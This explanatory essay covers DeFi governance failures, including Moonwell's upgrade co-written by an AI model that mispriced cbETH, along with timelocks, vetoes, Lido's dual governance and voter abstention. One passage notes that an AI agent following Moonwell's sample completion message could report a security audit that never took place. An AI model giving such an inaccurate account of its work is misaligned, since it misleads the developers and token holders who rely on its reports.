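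In June 2025, the developer Interchain Labs confirmed that, besides the freelancers, another person with links to North Korea had contributed to Cosmos code between 2022 and 2024 while working for the previous maintainers. It found no security problems, according to The Block's *Interchain Labs says former Cosmos maintainers unknowingly onboarded North Korea-linked actor* (2025).

### What voters need to know about an author

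An author's history is useful evidence for voters who cannot evaluate code themselves and have to decide how much outside review to demand. Code does the same thing whoever wrote it, so anyone who can judge it by its contents has good reason to do so.

Suppose that one in 1,000 upgrades by ordinary developers contains a planted flaw, and that an audit misses 30% of such flaws. After a clean audit, the chance that a flaw remains is about one in 3,300. If the initial rate is instead one in ten for developers linked to a group known for theft, the chance after a clean audit is about one in 31. Their upgrades would need five independent clean audits to reach the level of risk that ordinary developers' upgrades reach after one.

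The one in ten is a guess. CoinDesk found that many North Korean workers did their jobs much like anyone else and sent their wages home. But it also described a theft at Sushi, a trading project on Ethereum. Sushi lost $3 million in September 2021 after a freelancer inserted malicious code into a platform Sushi had built, and got the money back after threatening to involve the FBI. A blockchain address tied to that freelancer and a supposed colleague sent most of its funds to Jun Kai and one other wallet. This connection would have given a voter good reason to want a new audit of Kai's code at the Hub.

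Publishing the names "Jun Kai" and "Sarawut Sanit" in the proposal would not have helped. The workers CoinDesk investigated used false identity documents, passed reference checks and often had genuine work histories. Many honest blockchain developers also work anonymously, and requiring legal names would drive some of them away.

Voters would benefit more from knowing who takes responsibility for the code and who, other than its authors, reviewed the final version. If an audit found serious faults, they also need to know who fixed them and whether the auditor checked the fixes. A lay voter can understand these facts and compare them across proposals. The facts are just as relevant when an AI model writes some of the code, as one later did at the lending project Moonwell.

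Voters also needed to hear what Manian had learned after the freelancers left. He was best placed to tell them but also had the most to lose by doing so. Paying North Korean workers is illegal in the United States even when the employer does not know who they are, and other companies told CoinDesk that they had stayed silent for fear of publicity or legal trouble. Validators and other developers had good reason to warn voters but did not know what Manian had learned.

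Manian could have told the Hub's security staff in confidence, or asked for a new audit without publicly accusing anyone. A standard disclosure rule would have made that more likely. The Hub could require the sponsor of every upgrade to state who reviewed the final code and whether the sponsor knows of any reason for further review. A dishonest sponsor could still lie, but one who wanted to stay silent would have to either disclose the problem or sign a false statement, which is harder to excuse later than silence.

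## Moonwell: an upgrade co-written by an AI model

Moonwell is a lending project that runs mainly on Base and Optimism, two blockchains built on top of Ethereum. In February 2026 its token holders approved MIP-X43, an upgrade with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 credited as a co-author. Once the upgrade took effect, Moonwell valued one kind of collateral at about one two-thousandth of its market price. Traders seized that collateral from roughly 181 borrowers for almost nothing, and Moonwell ended up with about $1.78 million of bad debt, which is loans that the remaining collateral could not cover.

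As at Compound and Euler, a known developer had made an honest mistake. This one was much easier to see because it showed up in a single price.

### A ratio used as a price

Like Euler, Moonwell lets traders take over unsafe loans in return for discounted collateral. MIP-X43 installed contracts called wrappers, which let Moonwell keep part of the traders' profit. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the upgrade extended these wrappers to the remaining markets on Base and Optimism and took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC on February 15.

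One of the markets was for cbETH, a token that represents ether staked through the exchange Coinbase. Each cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether because it includes accumulated staking rewards. To price cbETH in dollars, an oracle has to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ether. The new setup left out the multiplication, so Moonwell read the ratio itself as a number of dollars:

| | Correct calculation | After MIP-X43 |
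|---|---|---|
| Value of one cbETH in ether | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Dollar price of ether | about $1,964 | not used |
| Reported price of one cbETH | about $2,200 | $1.12 |
| Reported value of 10 cbETH | about $22,000 | $11.20 |

Moonwell's own post-mortem, which Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes, gives the same explanation.

### How traders and borrowers used the wrong price

Suppose someone had borrowed $10,000 against the 10 cbETH in the table. Moonwell's code now treated the loan as almost entirely unsecured. A trader could repay about $11 of the debt, take all 10 cbETH and make nearly $22,000. The borrower would lose the collateral but keep the $10,000, and the remaining debt of about $9,989 would have no collateral.

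Automated trading programs began doing this in the same block as the upgrade and seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. A smaller group of users exploited the price by borrowing cbETH against very little collateral. Rekt's breakdown of the bad debt includes about $1.03 million in cbETH, or roughly 470 tokens, which Moonwell valued at $1.12 each, or about $526 in total. Most of the other bad debt was in wrapped ether ($479,000) and the dollar-pegged currency USDC ($233,000).

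Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the incorrect price and cut the borrowing limit to 0.01 cbETH within four minutes. This ended the cheap borrowing, but traders could still seize collateral from existing loans. Correcting the price required a vote and a timelock that together took five days, and the post-mortem says nobody could bypass them. Compound had faced a similar wait of seven days in 2021.

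Moonwell later calculated that borrowers lost a net total of about $2.68 million between February 14 and 18. It valued cbETH at $2,200 per token in this calculation, so 1,096 cbETH would account for only $2.41 million. The larger figure probably includes collateral that traders seized after the first count.

Adding the $2.68 million to the $1.78 million of bad debt would count some money twice. Moonwell took the value of each borrower's seized collateral and subtracted only the debt that traders had repaid. In the example above, that gives a loss of about $21,989. If the borrower never repays the remaining $9,989 of debt, their real loss is about $12,000, and the $9,989 is already part of the bad debt.

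### A repayment plan that relied on future fees

Moonwell had little money to compensate the borrowers. In November 2025, holders had voted to spend its reserves on bad debt from an earlier incident. Fechuky's *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves* put those reserves at about $1.7 million and noted that a separate $3.7 million shortfall would remain.

The recovery plan offered about $310,000 immediately, or 12 cents for each dollar lost. The other $2.37 million would come from future fees, including income from the wrappers, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026). Payments would run for up to 12 months, and borrowers would lose any money unclaimed by then, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026).

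The $310,000 belonged to a different DAO, Apollo, whose holders had used a token called MFAM to vote on decisions about Moonwell's markets on the Moonriver blockchain. Moonwell had closed those markets in January. The plan needed approval from MFAM holders and then from Moonwell's main DAO, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026). In return for merging their DAO into Moonwell's, MFAM holders would receive Moonwell's main token.

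In March, an attacker bought about 40 million MFAM for roughly $1,800 and submitted a proposal that would give them control of the Moonriver markets, putting about $1.08 million of users' money at risk. Buying the tokens, submitting the proposal and reaching the quorum took 11 minutes, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). The attacker titled the proposal "Protocol Recovery - Admin Migration", which a hurried voter could have confused with the real recovery plan. A day before voting closed, 68% of the votes were against it, DL News reported, and an emergency guardian could still take control away from the attacker.

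Moonwell's ability to pay from future fees then got worse. In August 2026 an attacker manipulated the price of another token that Moonwell accepted as collateral and took almost $9 million (Harrison, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, 2026). Moonwell responded by cutting every borrowing limit to practically zero, which stops new loans and so reduces its fees. In November a lender in its market for cbBTC, a bitcoin-backed token, also asked for a repayment plan. Assets covered only about 22% of deposits in that market (Basis Desk, *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan*, 2026). It is unclear how much the 181 borrowers have received, but other creditors now have claims on the same project.

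### Seven chances to catch the error

The code for MIP-X43 was in pull request 578, a request to merge a set of changes into Moonwell's code. It passed through several checks before it took effect:

| Check | What happened | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Core developer anajuliabit submitted the change | The wrong price, by looking up what the new cbETH oracle reported |
| AI co-author | Claude Opus 4.6 made several edits | The missing multiplication, by tracing how each price was calculated |
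| Automated review | GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool, read all four changed files and left four comments | The missing multiplication |
| Human review | Reviewers accepted the change | The missing multiplication, or the lack of a price test |
| Tests | Tests existed, but none checked whether prices were plausible | A 99.95% fall in the price of cbETH |
| Audit | An audit from 2023 covered older oracle contracts | The error, if auditors had reviewed the new version |
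| Token vote | Holders approved the upgrade | The lack of a price comparison or a recent audit |

One of Claude's edits added a test of oracle prices, but it checked only that each price was greater than zero, to catch negative prices. The faulty cbETH price of $1.12 passed because the test didn't check whether positive prices were plausible.

In a better test, a developer would have run the upgrade on a copy of the blockchain and compared every price just before and just after. Installing a wrapper should not change an asset's price, so any noticeable difference would have been a fault. The developer would not have needed to know anything about cbETH, and almost anyone could have understood the result. If the proposal had included a table showing cbETH at $2,200 before the upgrade and $1.12 after it, a token holder who could not read code could have objected.

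Finding the fault required querying the new oracle for a price, as with Compound's faulty oracle in 2022. Comparing the proposal's description with its payload would have been less useful, because the proposal installed the wrappers it was meant to install.

The audit in the table, Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, explicitly excluded features added after the version it reviewed. Neither Rekt nor Protos mentions an audit of MIP-X43 itself.

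Rekt reports that 99.1% of votes were in favor but does not give the turnout, so the figure could represent many holders or only a few. Moonwell's holders did not approve everything so readily. In July 2025 they voted on a proposal to replace the project's existing wrapper with one from a competitor, Api3. According to the proposal, Api3's system had earned Moonwell much more money. Holders of Moonwell's token, WELL, cast about 196.5 million votes, 62% of them against, according to DefiLlama's *Moonwell Governance*. They cast only 60.5 million in the November vote on using reserves. Holders apparently had strong opinions about which supplier to use, a commercial question that they could debate without reading code.

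Moonwell had also lost an outside reviewer. Its security council once included a developer from Solidity Labs, the firm that designed the earlier wrapper. When he stepped back from the project in mid-2025, holders replaced him with anajuliabit, an internal developer. Moonwell Governance's *Nomination* (2025) records 86% in favor, with the rest abstaining. The proposal reasonably argued that she knew the code well and could respond quickly in an emergency. But if she was still on the council in February, one of its technical experts was the upgrade's author and could not check it independently.

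### Earlier pricing failures

Moonwell had reason to test for implausible prices before it adopted any AI-assisted upgrade in 2026. During a market crash on October 10, 2025, its oracles priced three tokens well below their prices on some exchanges. An attacker borrowed the tokens cheaply and sold them for more, leaving $1.7 million of bad debt.

On November 4 an oracle reported that one wrsETH, a token that normally tracks the price of ether, was worth about 1.65 million ether. That was about $5.8 billion, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker exploited the price within 30 seconds, leaving Moonwell with $3.7 million of bad debt. A week later Behnke, writing for Moonwell's former auditor Halborn, pointed out that the project had no safeguard against unrealistic prices. Halborn sells security services,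 so it had an interest in recommending more of them, but the February failure showed that the advice was sound.

The three incidents had different causes. The bad price in November came from Chainlink, an outside supplier, while the one in February came from Moonwell's own upgrade. A rule that suspended a market whenever its price suddenly changed by more than, say, 90% would have caught both. It might not have prevented the October loss, because prices were wrong by much less then.

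Contributors were already considering changes to Moonwell's oracles when holders voted on the reserves in November. Three months later, the project still had no test that would stop an upgrade from pricing a $2,200 asset at $1.12.

### How much blame the AI model deserves

On February 17 a smart contract auditor known as Pashov linked the loss to "vibe coding" with Claude, ForkLog reported. Vibe coding means having an AI model write software while paying little attention to the code. The accusation spread quickly. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude had co-authored.

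The public evidence shows only that Claude missed a mistake in code it was helping to edit. Copilot and the human reviewers missed it too. A co-author credit applies to a whole batch of changes and does not show who wrote each line. Rekt lists Claude's specific contributions: the test for negative prices, a related fix to how the code validated numbers, a way to avoid installing the same wrapper twice, and the removal of an unused import. None of them set the price of cbETH, but Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error.

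Pashov later softened his criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he acknowledged that even a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy likewise argued that automated tests catch this kind of error no matter who wrote the code, and that a person should also have checked the upgrade by hand.

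Errors in oracle settings are common enough to make this defense credible. In March 2026, two mismatched settings caused the lending project Aave to price a staked-ether token about 2.85% too low, which led to about $26 million of liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). Moonwell's price was wrong by a far larger percentage, but Aave's error affected far more money, and a test that rejects only absurd prices would have missed Aave's error.

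AI could have contributed to Moonwell's loss without writing the faulty setting. Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin warned that AI is "really good at convincing you that your code is good". Claude's edits were tidy and included extra error checks, which might have made the reviewers less suspicious. The reviewers have not explained what they looked at, so it is hard to know whether this happened.

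AI may also have left people with less time to check each change. Protos reported that anajuliabit's public profile showed more than 1,000 commits, or saved batches of changes, in the previous week, an average of about one every ten minutes. Nobody could closely examine 1,000 substantial changes in a week, but many commits are small and some of these may have been automatic, so the number does not prove that she worked carelessly. If AI lets a developer produce code much faster, the project needs more reviewers or better automatic tests to keep up.

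Ohtamaa also gave the code to Claude after the loss and asked which oracle address was wrong, and why. This was much easier than reviewing the upgrade beforehand, because the question revealed that there was an error and what kind it was. Copilot's review was closer to that task, and it missed the problem. In experiments on misleading proposals, Cai and colleagues similarly found that a model's success depended heavily on how they worded the question. A reviewer at Moonwell might have done better to ask the model to calculate the dollar price of every asset after the upgrade than to ask it to look for bugs.

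One incident cannot establish whether AI makes upgrades more dangerous. If a project uses AI for 90% of its upgrades, about 90% of its faulty upgrades will involve AI even if AI has no effect on the error rate. Researchers would need to compare similar upgrades written with and without AI, including upgrades that caused no trouble. MIP-X43 is better evidence about how well review works, because an AI co-author, an AI reviewer and human reviewers all examined the code and none of them stopped an error that one price comparison would have revealed.

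### What disclosing AI's role would achieve

Moonwell disclosed Claude's help with the upgrade in a message attached to the code. Few token holders are likely to read such messages, and the disclosure attracted wide attention only after the loss. A project could require the same disclosure in the proposal's description, where voters would see it.

A label disclosing that an AI model helped write the upgrade probably would not have stopped MIP-X43 on its own. Voters who see such a label still don't know which parts the model wrote or whether anyone checked them. If most upgrades carry the label, voters will learn to ignore it or have to demand extra review for almost everything. In that case, a project might as well set the same standard of review for every upgrade.

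A disclosure rule could also discourage honesty. Critics could blame Claude for Moonwell's loss because the developer had left the credit in place. Another developer who saw the reaction would have a reason to delete such a credit, and voters usually could not tell. Projects can reduce this temptation by asking for evidence that is useful whoever wrote the code, such as test results and the names of people who reviewed the final version.

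Detailed records of AI use would still help after a failure. If Moonwell had published which lines Claude wrote and what the developer asked it to do, outsiders could have settled much of the dispute over blame. Other projects could then have learned whether the main problem was the model's code, the developer's instructions or the review.

Some of Moonwell's instructions to AI tools are public. *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper*, a change to the project's code from November 2025, includes long directions for an AI agent that writes or reviews smart contracts. These directions, which may not have applied to MIP-X43, tell the agent to consider oracle security and achieve complete test coverage, but don't tell it to compare new prices with market prices. Using the same directions for writing and reviewing also makes both more likely to miss the same problems.

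The directions include a sample message for the agent to send when it finishes, which reports 100% test coverage and a security audit "with zero critical issues". An agent that followed the sample too closely could report an audit that never took place. Voters should therefore ask to see the auditor's report and the test results. For an oracle upgrade, those results should include the price of every asset before and after the change.

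## What timelocks, pauses and vetoes add

Moonwell's borrowers waited five days for a corrected price because a repair there needs the same vote and timelock as any other change. Pahari and colleagues examined 24 large DAOs that vote on the blockchain itself and found that 15 require a wait of one to three days before anyone can run approved code. The other nine require no wait.

A delay only provides time. It can prevent harm if, during that time, someone competent finds the fault, users withdraw their money, or someone cancels the change.

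### A reader, an exit and a power to stop

At Synthetify, a proposal to steal the project's money was open to inspection for seven days and nobody objected. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a lack of documentation explaining how members could take part. Even a month's delay would not have helped if nobody was reading the proposals.

Users can escape a bad change only if they can leave before it takes effect. Depositors at a lending project can often withdraw within minutes, but people who stake ether through Lido may have to wait weeks or months when many others are leaving, according to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*. Three days' notice would help them little. Leaving also doesn't protect a DAO's treasury, which all the token holders jointly own. If a proposal would empty it, a holder can only sell their tokens, which passes the loss to the buyer.

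According to ENS's documentation, its timelock held approved proposals for two days, but canceling one required the same voting process that had approved it. An attacker with enough votes to pass a proposal to steal funds could therefore also have blocked its cancellation. As a stopgap, ENS delegated 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals.

The power to cancel a proposal also helps only if someone uses it. At Yuan Finance, an attacker acquired tokens and used them to pass a malicious proposal. A person or group held a veto, but Pahari and colleagues report that the proposal went ahead because nobody used it.

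### How much a longer delay catches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers find a given fault at a steady rate of 0.2 a day, which means it takes them five days on average. The chance that they find it within t days is 1 − e^(−0.2t). They would then find the fault 33% of the time during a two-day delay and 75% of the time during a seven-day delay.

How much reviewers catch depends on the rate of review multiplied by the length of the delay, so a project can increase the rate instead of waiting longer. With 3.5 times as much reviewing, they would catch as much in two days as they otherwise would in seven. If nobody is reviewing, a delay of any length has no benefit.

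Waiting also does little about faults that are very hard to find. Euler's faulty function went unreported for eight months. If such faults took eight months to find on average, about 3% of them would be found during a seven-day delay and about 12% during a 30-day delay.

These figures hold only if somebody can act on the discovery. If a guardian cancels in time after 80% of warnings, the seven-day delay in the first example stops the fault 60% of the time instead of 75%.

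### When the same delay blocks the repair

Now suppose that the fault costs users $1 million a day once the change takes effect, and that a repair has to wait as long as the original change did. The table gives the average loss for each faulty change, with and without a guardian who can pause the system within an hour:

| Delay | Chance that the fault gets through | Average loss without a pause | Average loss with a pause |
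|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 67% | $1.34 million | $28,000 |
| 7 days | 25% | $1.73 million | $10,000 |

Without a pause, the seven-day delay catches more than twice as many faults as the two-day delay but leads to a larger average loss, because each fault that gets through does damage for seven days instead of two. With a pause, the longer delay is better, so a project can accept slower upgrades if it can stop the system quickly in an emergency.

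Actual response times differ about as much as this example assumes. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 thefts and failures since 2016 and verifies the details of 52 emergency interventions. Small groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, and councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes. Interventions that required a vote took days to weeks. The five voted interventions had the highest success score, 87.8%, but they were mostly efforts to recover or redistribute money, in some cases after someone else had frozen it, so they are poor evidence that a vote can stop a theft in progress.

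After Compound's overpayments in 2021, the Tally Newsletter suggested another solution, a fast-track vote with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. The newsletter pointed out that this would keep emergency decisions within the token-voting system. But Beanstalk's emergency function was a fast track of this kind, and an attacker borrowed enough votes to use it.

Lido can pause quickly but upgrades slowly. Three members of a six-person committee can halt withdrawals for 11 days, after which the contracts restart automatically unless token holders vote to extend the pause. Lido set the length at twice the DAO's reaction time plus one day, which implies a reaction time of five days. This leaves time for a second vote if the first misses its quorum.

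In November 2025, an attacker exploited a bug in the trading project Balancer's pools of deposits, only some of which could still be paused, allowing an unusually direct comparison. Balancer's developers could pause each pool only for a limited period, so that users would eventually not have to trust them. Elem and Talmon report that the theft succeeded in an older group of pools whose period had expired, while a pause contained the loss in a newer group.

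A pause only helps if it covers the function that is failing. Compound's guardian could stop new loans but not the faulty rewards, and Moonwell's risk manager stopped cheap borrowing but not the seizure of collateral. After the Balancer theft, the blockchain Sonic froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. Elem and Talmon say 78.5% of the money there was still lost, because the attacker had signed a permission that let an unfrozen address move it.

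### What delays did in the earlier incidents

The time in the second column includes voting and any review period:

| Incident | Time before the change took effect | Did anyone use it to prevent the harm? | Did a delay slow the repair? | Did emergency powers limit the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound rewards, 2021 | A week | No | Yes, for nine days | No, the guardian could not stop rewards |
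| Beanstalk, April 2022 | One day | No, the founders saw the proposals but did not act | No, the theft took one transaction | No, the founders paused the project afterward |
| Juno, May 2022 | About ten days | No | Yes, but the tokens could not go anywhere | No |
| Compound price feed, August 2022 | About a week | No | Yes, for a week | No, but the frozen market kept its funds |
| Euler, 2022–2023 | A vote, then eight months in use before the theft | No | No, the money was already gone | No |
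| Tornado Cash, May 2023 | Probably about five days | No | Yes, but the attacker controlled the votes anyway | No |
| Synthetify, October 2023 | Seven days | No | No, the money was already gone | No |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | A vote and a timelock | No | Yes, for five days | Partly, by ending cheap borrowing within four minutes |

Nobody used the time to prevent the harm in any of these cases, but that was almost inevitable because the table includes only cases where something went wrong. The answers about repairs are more informative. Delaying the repair clearly worsened the damage in the Compound rewards case and at Moonwell, where money kept leaking out, and it prolonged the freeze in Compound's ether market. It made little difference where a thief took everything at once. A pause after execution would usually have been too late for those thefts too, and only someone who acted before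 execution could have helped.

### Proposals that people stopped in time

On July 7, 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to take control of Yam Finance's reserves, worth more than $3 million. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the project detected the proposal two days later and prevented the theft. Ma and colleagues write that the attacker copied the text of an earlier proposal about returning rewards to the DAO, but the new proposal's code transferred ownership of the voting contract. They list a loss of $3.1 million, which seems to be the amount at risk, since the project said it had stopped the attack.

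Indexed Finance's token holders narrowly voted down a takeover in 2023 after a failed blackmailer revealed it. Someone watching the neglected project had noticed the proposal and demanded a share of the proceeds for staying silent. The attacker apparently refused, so the blackmailer told a former contributor, Laurence Day, who alerted about 30,000 followers, according to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and to the holders' unorthodox plan to lock the assets away forever. The DAO later gave control of its timelock to a group of former contributors.

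Other projects relied on a veto. At Venus, most of the votes cast supported a proposal that would have handed over the treasury, but the holder of the veto canceled it. Compound had no veto in July 2024, when a group with bought and borrowed tokens won a vote to receive 499,000 COMP. The proposal never took effect because the two sides agreed to a compromise that directed some of Compound's profits to people who staked COMP, according to Sigma Prime's *Common Vulnerabilities*. Compound's holders then voted to appoint someone with a veto.

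A veto is also useful when honest voters appear to be winning. According to DL News, most votes in the March 2026 takeover attempt at Moonwell were against the proposal, but the security firm Blockful still urged the project to use its guardian in case the attacker was hiding more tokens to vote with at the last moment.

These cases are good evidence that a delay combined with a veto can stop a takeover, but much weaker evidence that it can stop faults in honest upgrades. Pahari and colleagues count nine Aave proposals that were canceled after approval, but a proposer may cancel because the market has changed, so it is unknown how many were faulty. At Compound, Arr00 withdrew the approved Proposal 63, which would have broken other applications, but opponents had already raised that problem during the vote. Developers who find their own bugs before execution have little reason to publicize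 them, so delays may have stopped many faults that nobody has counted.

### Sonne Finance: a delay that helped the attacker

Sonne Finance, a lending project built from a copy of Compound's code, lost about $20 million in May 2024 to a weakness its developers already knew about. In such code, an attacker can manipulate the value of deposits in a new, empty market. Thieves had used this method against at least three other projects since April 2023, according to CertiK's *Sonne Finance Incident Analysis*.

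Sonne had a safe procedure for opening a market. The developers would create it without letting anyone borrow against its deposits, add some deposits that nobody could ever withdraw, and only then allow borrowing. In a vote held from May 4 to 7, holders unanimously approved adding a market for a token called VELO.

The developers scheduled the creation of the market and the permission to borrow as separate transactions behind a two-day timelock. On Optimism, anyone could execute them once the two days were over. On May 14 an attacker triggered the permission to borrow before Sonne had made its protective deposit, and then did the following:

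1. The attacker made a tiny deposit and received two units, the smallest possible, of the token that represents a share of the market.
2. The attacker borrowed about 35.5 million VELO elsewhere and gave it to the market without taking any more shares. Each of the two units was now worth about 17.7 million VELO.
3. Using the two units as collateral, the attacker borrowed 265 wrapped ether from Sonne.
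4. The attacker withdrew almost all the VELO. This should have cost 1.999994 units, but the code rounded the number down to one.

The attacker could return the borrowed VELO and keep the ether, and repeated the process to drain other markets. Sonne noticed after 25 minutes and paused its markets, The Record reported. By then, according to Unchained, a researcher had protected the remaining $6.5 million by buying and depositing about $100 of VELO, so that the market was no longer empty.

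Adding VELO was a reasonable goal, and the scheduled steps were a sensible way to do it. The danger came from letting an outsider choose when to carry them out. The two-day wait gave honest readers time to notice this danger and the attacker time to prepare.

Behnke points out that Sonne could have prevented the theft by combining all the steps into one transaction or by limiting who could execute them, as it did on Base, the other blockchain it used. Combining the steps is better where possible, because limiting execution to certain people in effect gives them a veto, since they can refuse to act.

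### Lido: users who can lengthen the delay

Holders of Lido's governance token, LDO, decide on upgrades. The people who stake ether through Lido, a largely different group, hold a token called stETH and bear the losses if an upgrade goes wrong. Since mid-2025, a system called dual governance has let stETH holders delay a decision they object to and withdraw their ether before it takes effect.

An approved proposal normally waits four days. Objectors can place their stETH in a contract that counts it as opposition, and the consequences depend on how much they lock up, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*:

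| Share of all stETH locked in opposition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | The proposal goes ahead after the usual four days |
| 1% to 10% | The delay grows from 5 to 45 days |
| 10% or more when the delay ends | No proposal can take effect until all the objectors have withdrawn their ether |

If the delay grows evenly between the two thresholds, opposition of 5.5% would hold up the proposal for about 25 days. During that time, LDO holders can cancel the proposal and the objectors can take their tokens back. At 10%, the objectors can no longer withdraw their opposition. They cannot block the proposal permanently, because LDO holders can carry it out once the objectors have left.

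The system gives stETH holders a way out, but someone still has to evaluate each upgrade. A holder who can't do so has to learn from someone else that an upgrade is dangerous, and then persuade the owners of 1% of all stETH to act within four days. People who keep their stETH on an exchange must move it before they can take part. The system does not cover treasury spending, because that does not put stakers' ether at risk.

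In Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a forum participant asked whether someone could use the system to hold up a useful change. The reply was that even a short delay requires locking up 1% of the staked ether, which makes obstruction expensive. LDO holders approved the system in June 2025 by about 53.6 million votes to 20,000.

In July 2025, shortly after the launch, an anonymous researcher reported a flaw in the new contracts. A function meant to work only once during a mass exit could run repeatedly, so anyone could have prolonged the exit, blocking both new proposals and the objectors' withdrawals. Four firms had published audits of the system. Lido's *DG weakness reported through Immunefi* explains that an emergency committee was ready to intervene if opposition reached 1%, well before a mass exit could begin. Because the committee could act quickly, Lido's developers had time to test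 a repair and put it to a vote, a process they expected to take about two months. Nobody exploited the flaw, and the repair is now in use.

The committee's powers were due to expire on June 20, 2026. Lido's contributors proposed extending them by a year, partly because AI-assisted tools were finding more faults in code that had already passed audits. All seven committee members agreed to continue.

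Dual governance remains in force, but Lido's own accounts don't mention objectors reaching even the 1% threshold. Lido argues that the system can deter attacks without anyone triggering it. That is plausible, but the record would look the same if nobody had proposed anything harmful, or if stETH holders were not paying attention.

### Whether guardians bring back central control

A guardian who can cancel any decision brings back the need to trust a small group, which token voting is supposed to remove. The veto at Venus protected the treasury by overruling a majority of the votes cast. Onyx, another DAO, announced that five guardians had unanimously vetoed a series of community polls because many of them had bypassed the formal proposal process. The guardians may have applied the rules correctly, but nobody was trying to steal anything, and the veto let five people decide which polls counted.

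Defenders of guardians reply that a power to stop is much narrower than a power to change. Someone who steals upgrade keys can take all the money, while someone who steals veto keys can only block decisions. ENS built its security council on this principle. The council works through a contract that can only cancel approved proposals, and ENS's *Security Council* says the council cannot propose or amend anything. Lido (2026) similarly says its committees can pause contracts or switch them off, but cannot restart or change them on their own.

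Lido's description does not fit all its committees. In a long deadlock, a separate tiebreaker committee of outsiders can restart paused withdrawals and force through stuck proposals. Projects that start with only a power to stop may find they also need someone who can undo a stop.

Vetoes and pauses can also do serious harm. If a guardian had vetoed Compound's repair in 2021, users could have kept claiming COMP they had not earned. A pause on withdrawals keeps people from their own money. ENS acknowledges that attackers who captured its council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council. It therefore lets anyone take away the council's power after two years.

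Putting an expiry date on a pause power is also risky, as Balancer's older pools showed. Elem and Talmon recommend ending the power only after the code has met stated security conditions, such as a long period without critical bug reports. They also recommend requiring councils to seek regular reauthorization, an idea they take partly from constitutional law, where temporary powers can become routine. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948.

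A project that limits its guardians to pauses and vetoes also gives up some ability to recover losses. After the Balancer theft, seven people with emergency powers at StakeWise, a staking project, destroyed stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address the DAO controlled. They recovered $20.7 million, which no pause or veto could have done. But the same power could be used against any user, and StakeWise's team then started a vote to give it up.

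Guardians also face the same problem as voters, because they have to recognize a bad change before they can stop it. ENS's list of reasons for a veto covers malicious proposals, self-interested voting and breaches of its constitution. An honest coding mistake would fit only under a general provision for similar cases. Someone watching for theft needs to notice an unfamiliar author or an unexpected transfer, but catching an error like Compound's takes a programmer who reads the upgrade closely. One voter in Lido's forum called for regular drills for its committees. A drill could include an upgrade with a planted bug, to test whether committee members can find a fault as well as whether they respond.

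## Delegating the vote to people who know more

Token holders who know they can't judge a change can leave it to someone who can, either by abstaining and letting the remaining voters decide or by delegating their votes to a person of their choice. In theory both can help, but in experiments people delegated far too much. Token holders also have little evidence about which delegates can read code.

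### Why an uninformed voter may do better to abstain

In 1994 about 3.1 million people in Illinois voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) suggests that poorly informed voters skip such questions because abstaining can improve the result. The effort of going to the polls does not explain the gap, since these voters were already there, and neither does fatigue, since the amendment came first on the ballot.

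Suppose three people vote on an upgrade that has a 90% chance of being sound. One has read the code and knows whether the upgrade is sound. The other two know only the 90% figure. A coin toss settles any tie.

| What the two non-readers do | Result if the upgrade is sound | Result if it is faulty | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote yes | Passes | Passes | 90% |
| One votes yes, one abstains | Passes | Coin toss | 95% |
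| Both abstain | Passes | Fails | 100% |

A non-reader who expects the other non-reader to abstain can change the result by voting yes only if the upgrade is faulty, despite being 90% sure that it is sound. If the upgrade is sound, the reader votes yes and the non-reader's vote changes nothing. If it is faulty, the reader votes no, and a yes from the non-reader forces a coin toss.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The company that wins an oil lease has probably overestimated the lease's value, because every other bidder thought it was worth less. Bidders and voters should both consider what must be true if their own bid or vote decides the outcome.

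This advice depends on somebody having read the code. If nobody has, abstaining leaves the decision to people who know no more, or to an attacker, as happened at Synthetify. The advice also changes when some people always vote the same way. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of a large election, if these partisans favor one side, uninformed voters do better to vote for the other side, which cancels out the partisans and lets informed voters decide. By that logic, if a proposal's author and allies will vote yes whatever the code contains, a holder who hasn't read it may do better to vote no than to abstain.

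Real reviewers and voters usually fall somewhere between certainty and complete ignorance. Joseph McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the argument to people with different degrees of expertise. Everyone in his model has some reason to prefer one option, but many should still abstain.

### When delegation beats voting

Delegation gives a chosen expert extra votes. Liquid democracy is the general form, in which anyone can either vote on a question or pass their vote to anyone else. The idea goes back at least to Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in 1884.

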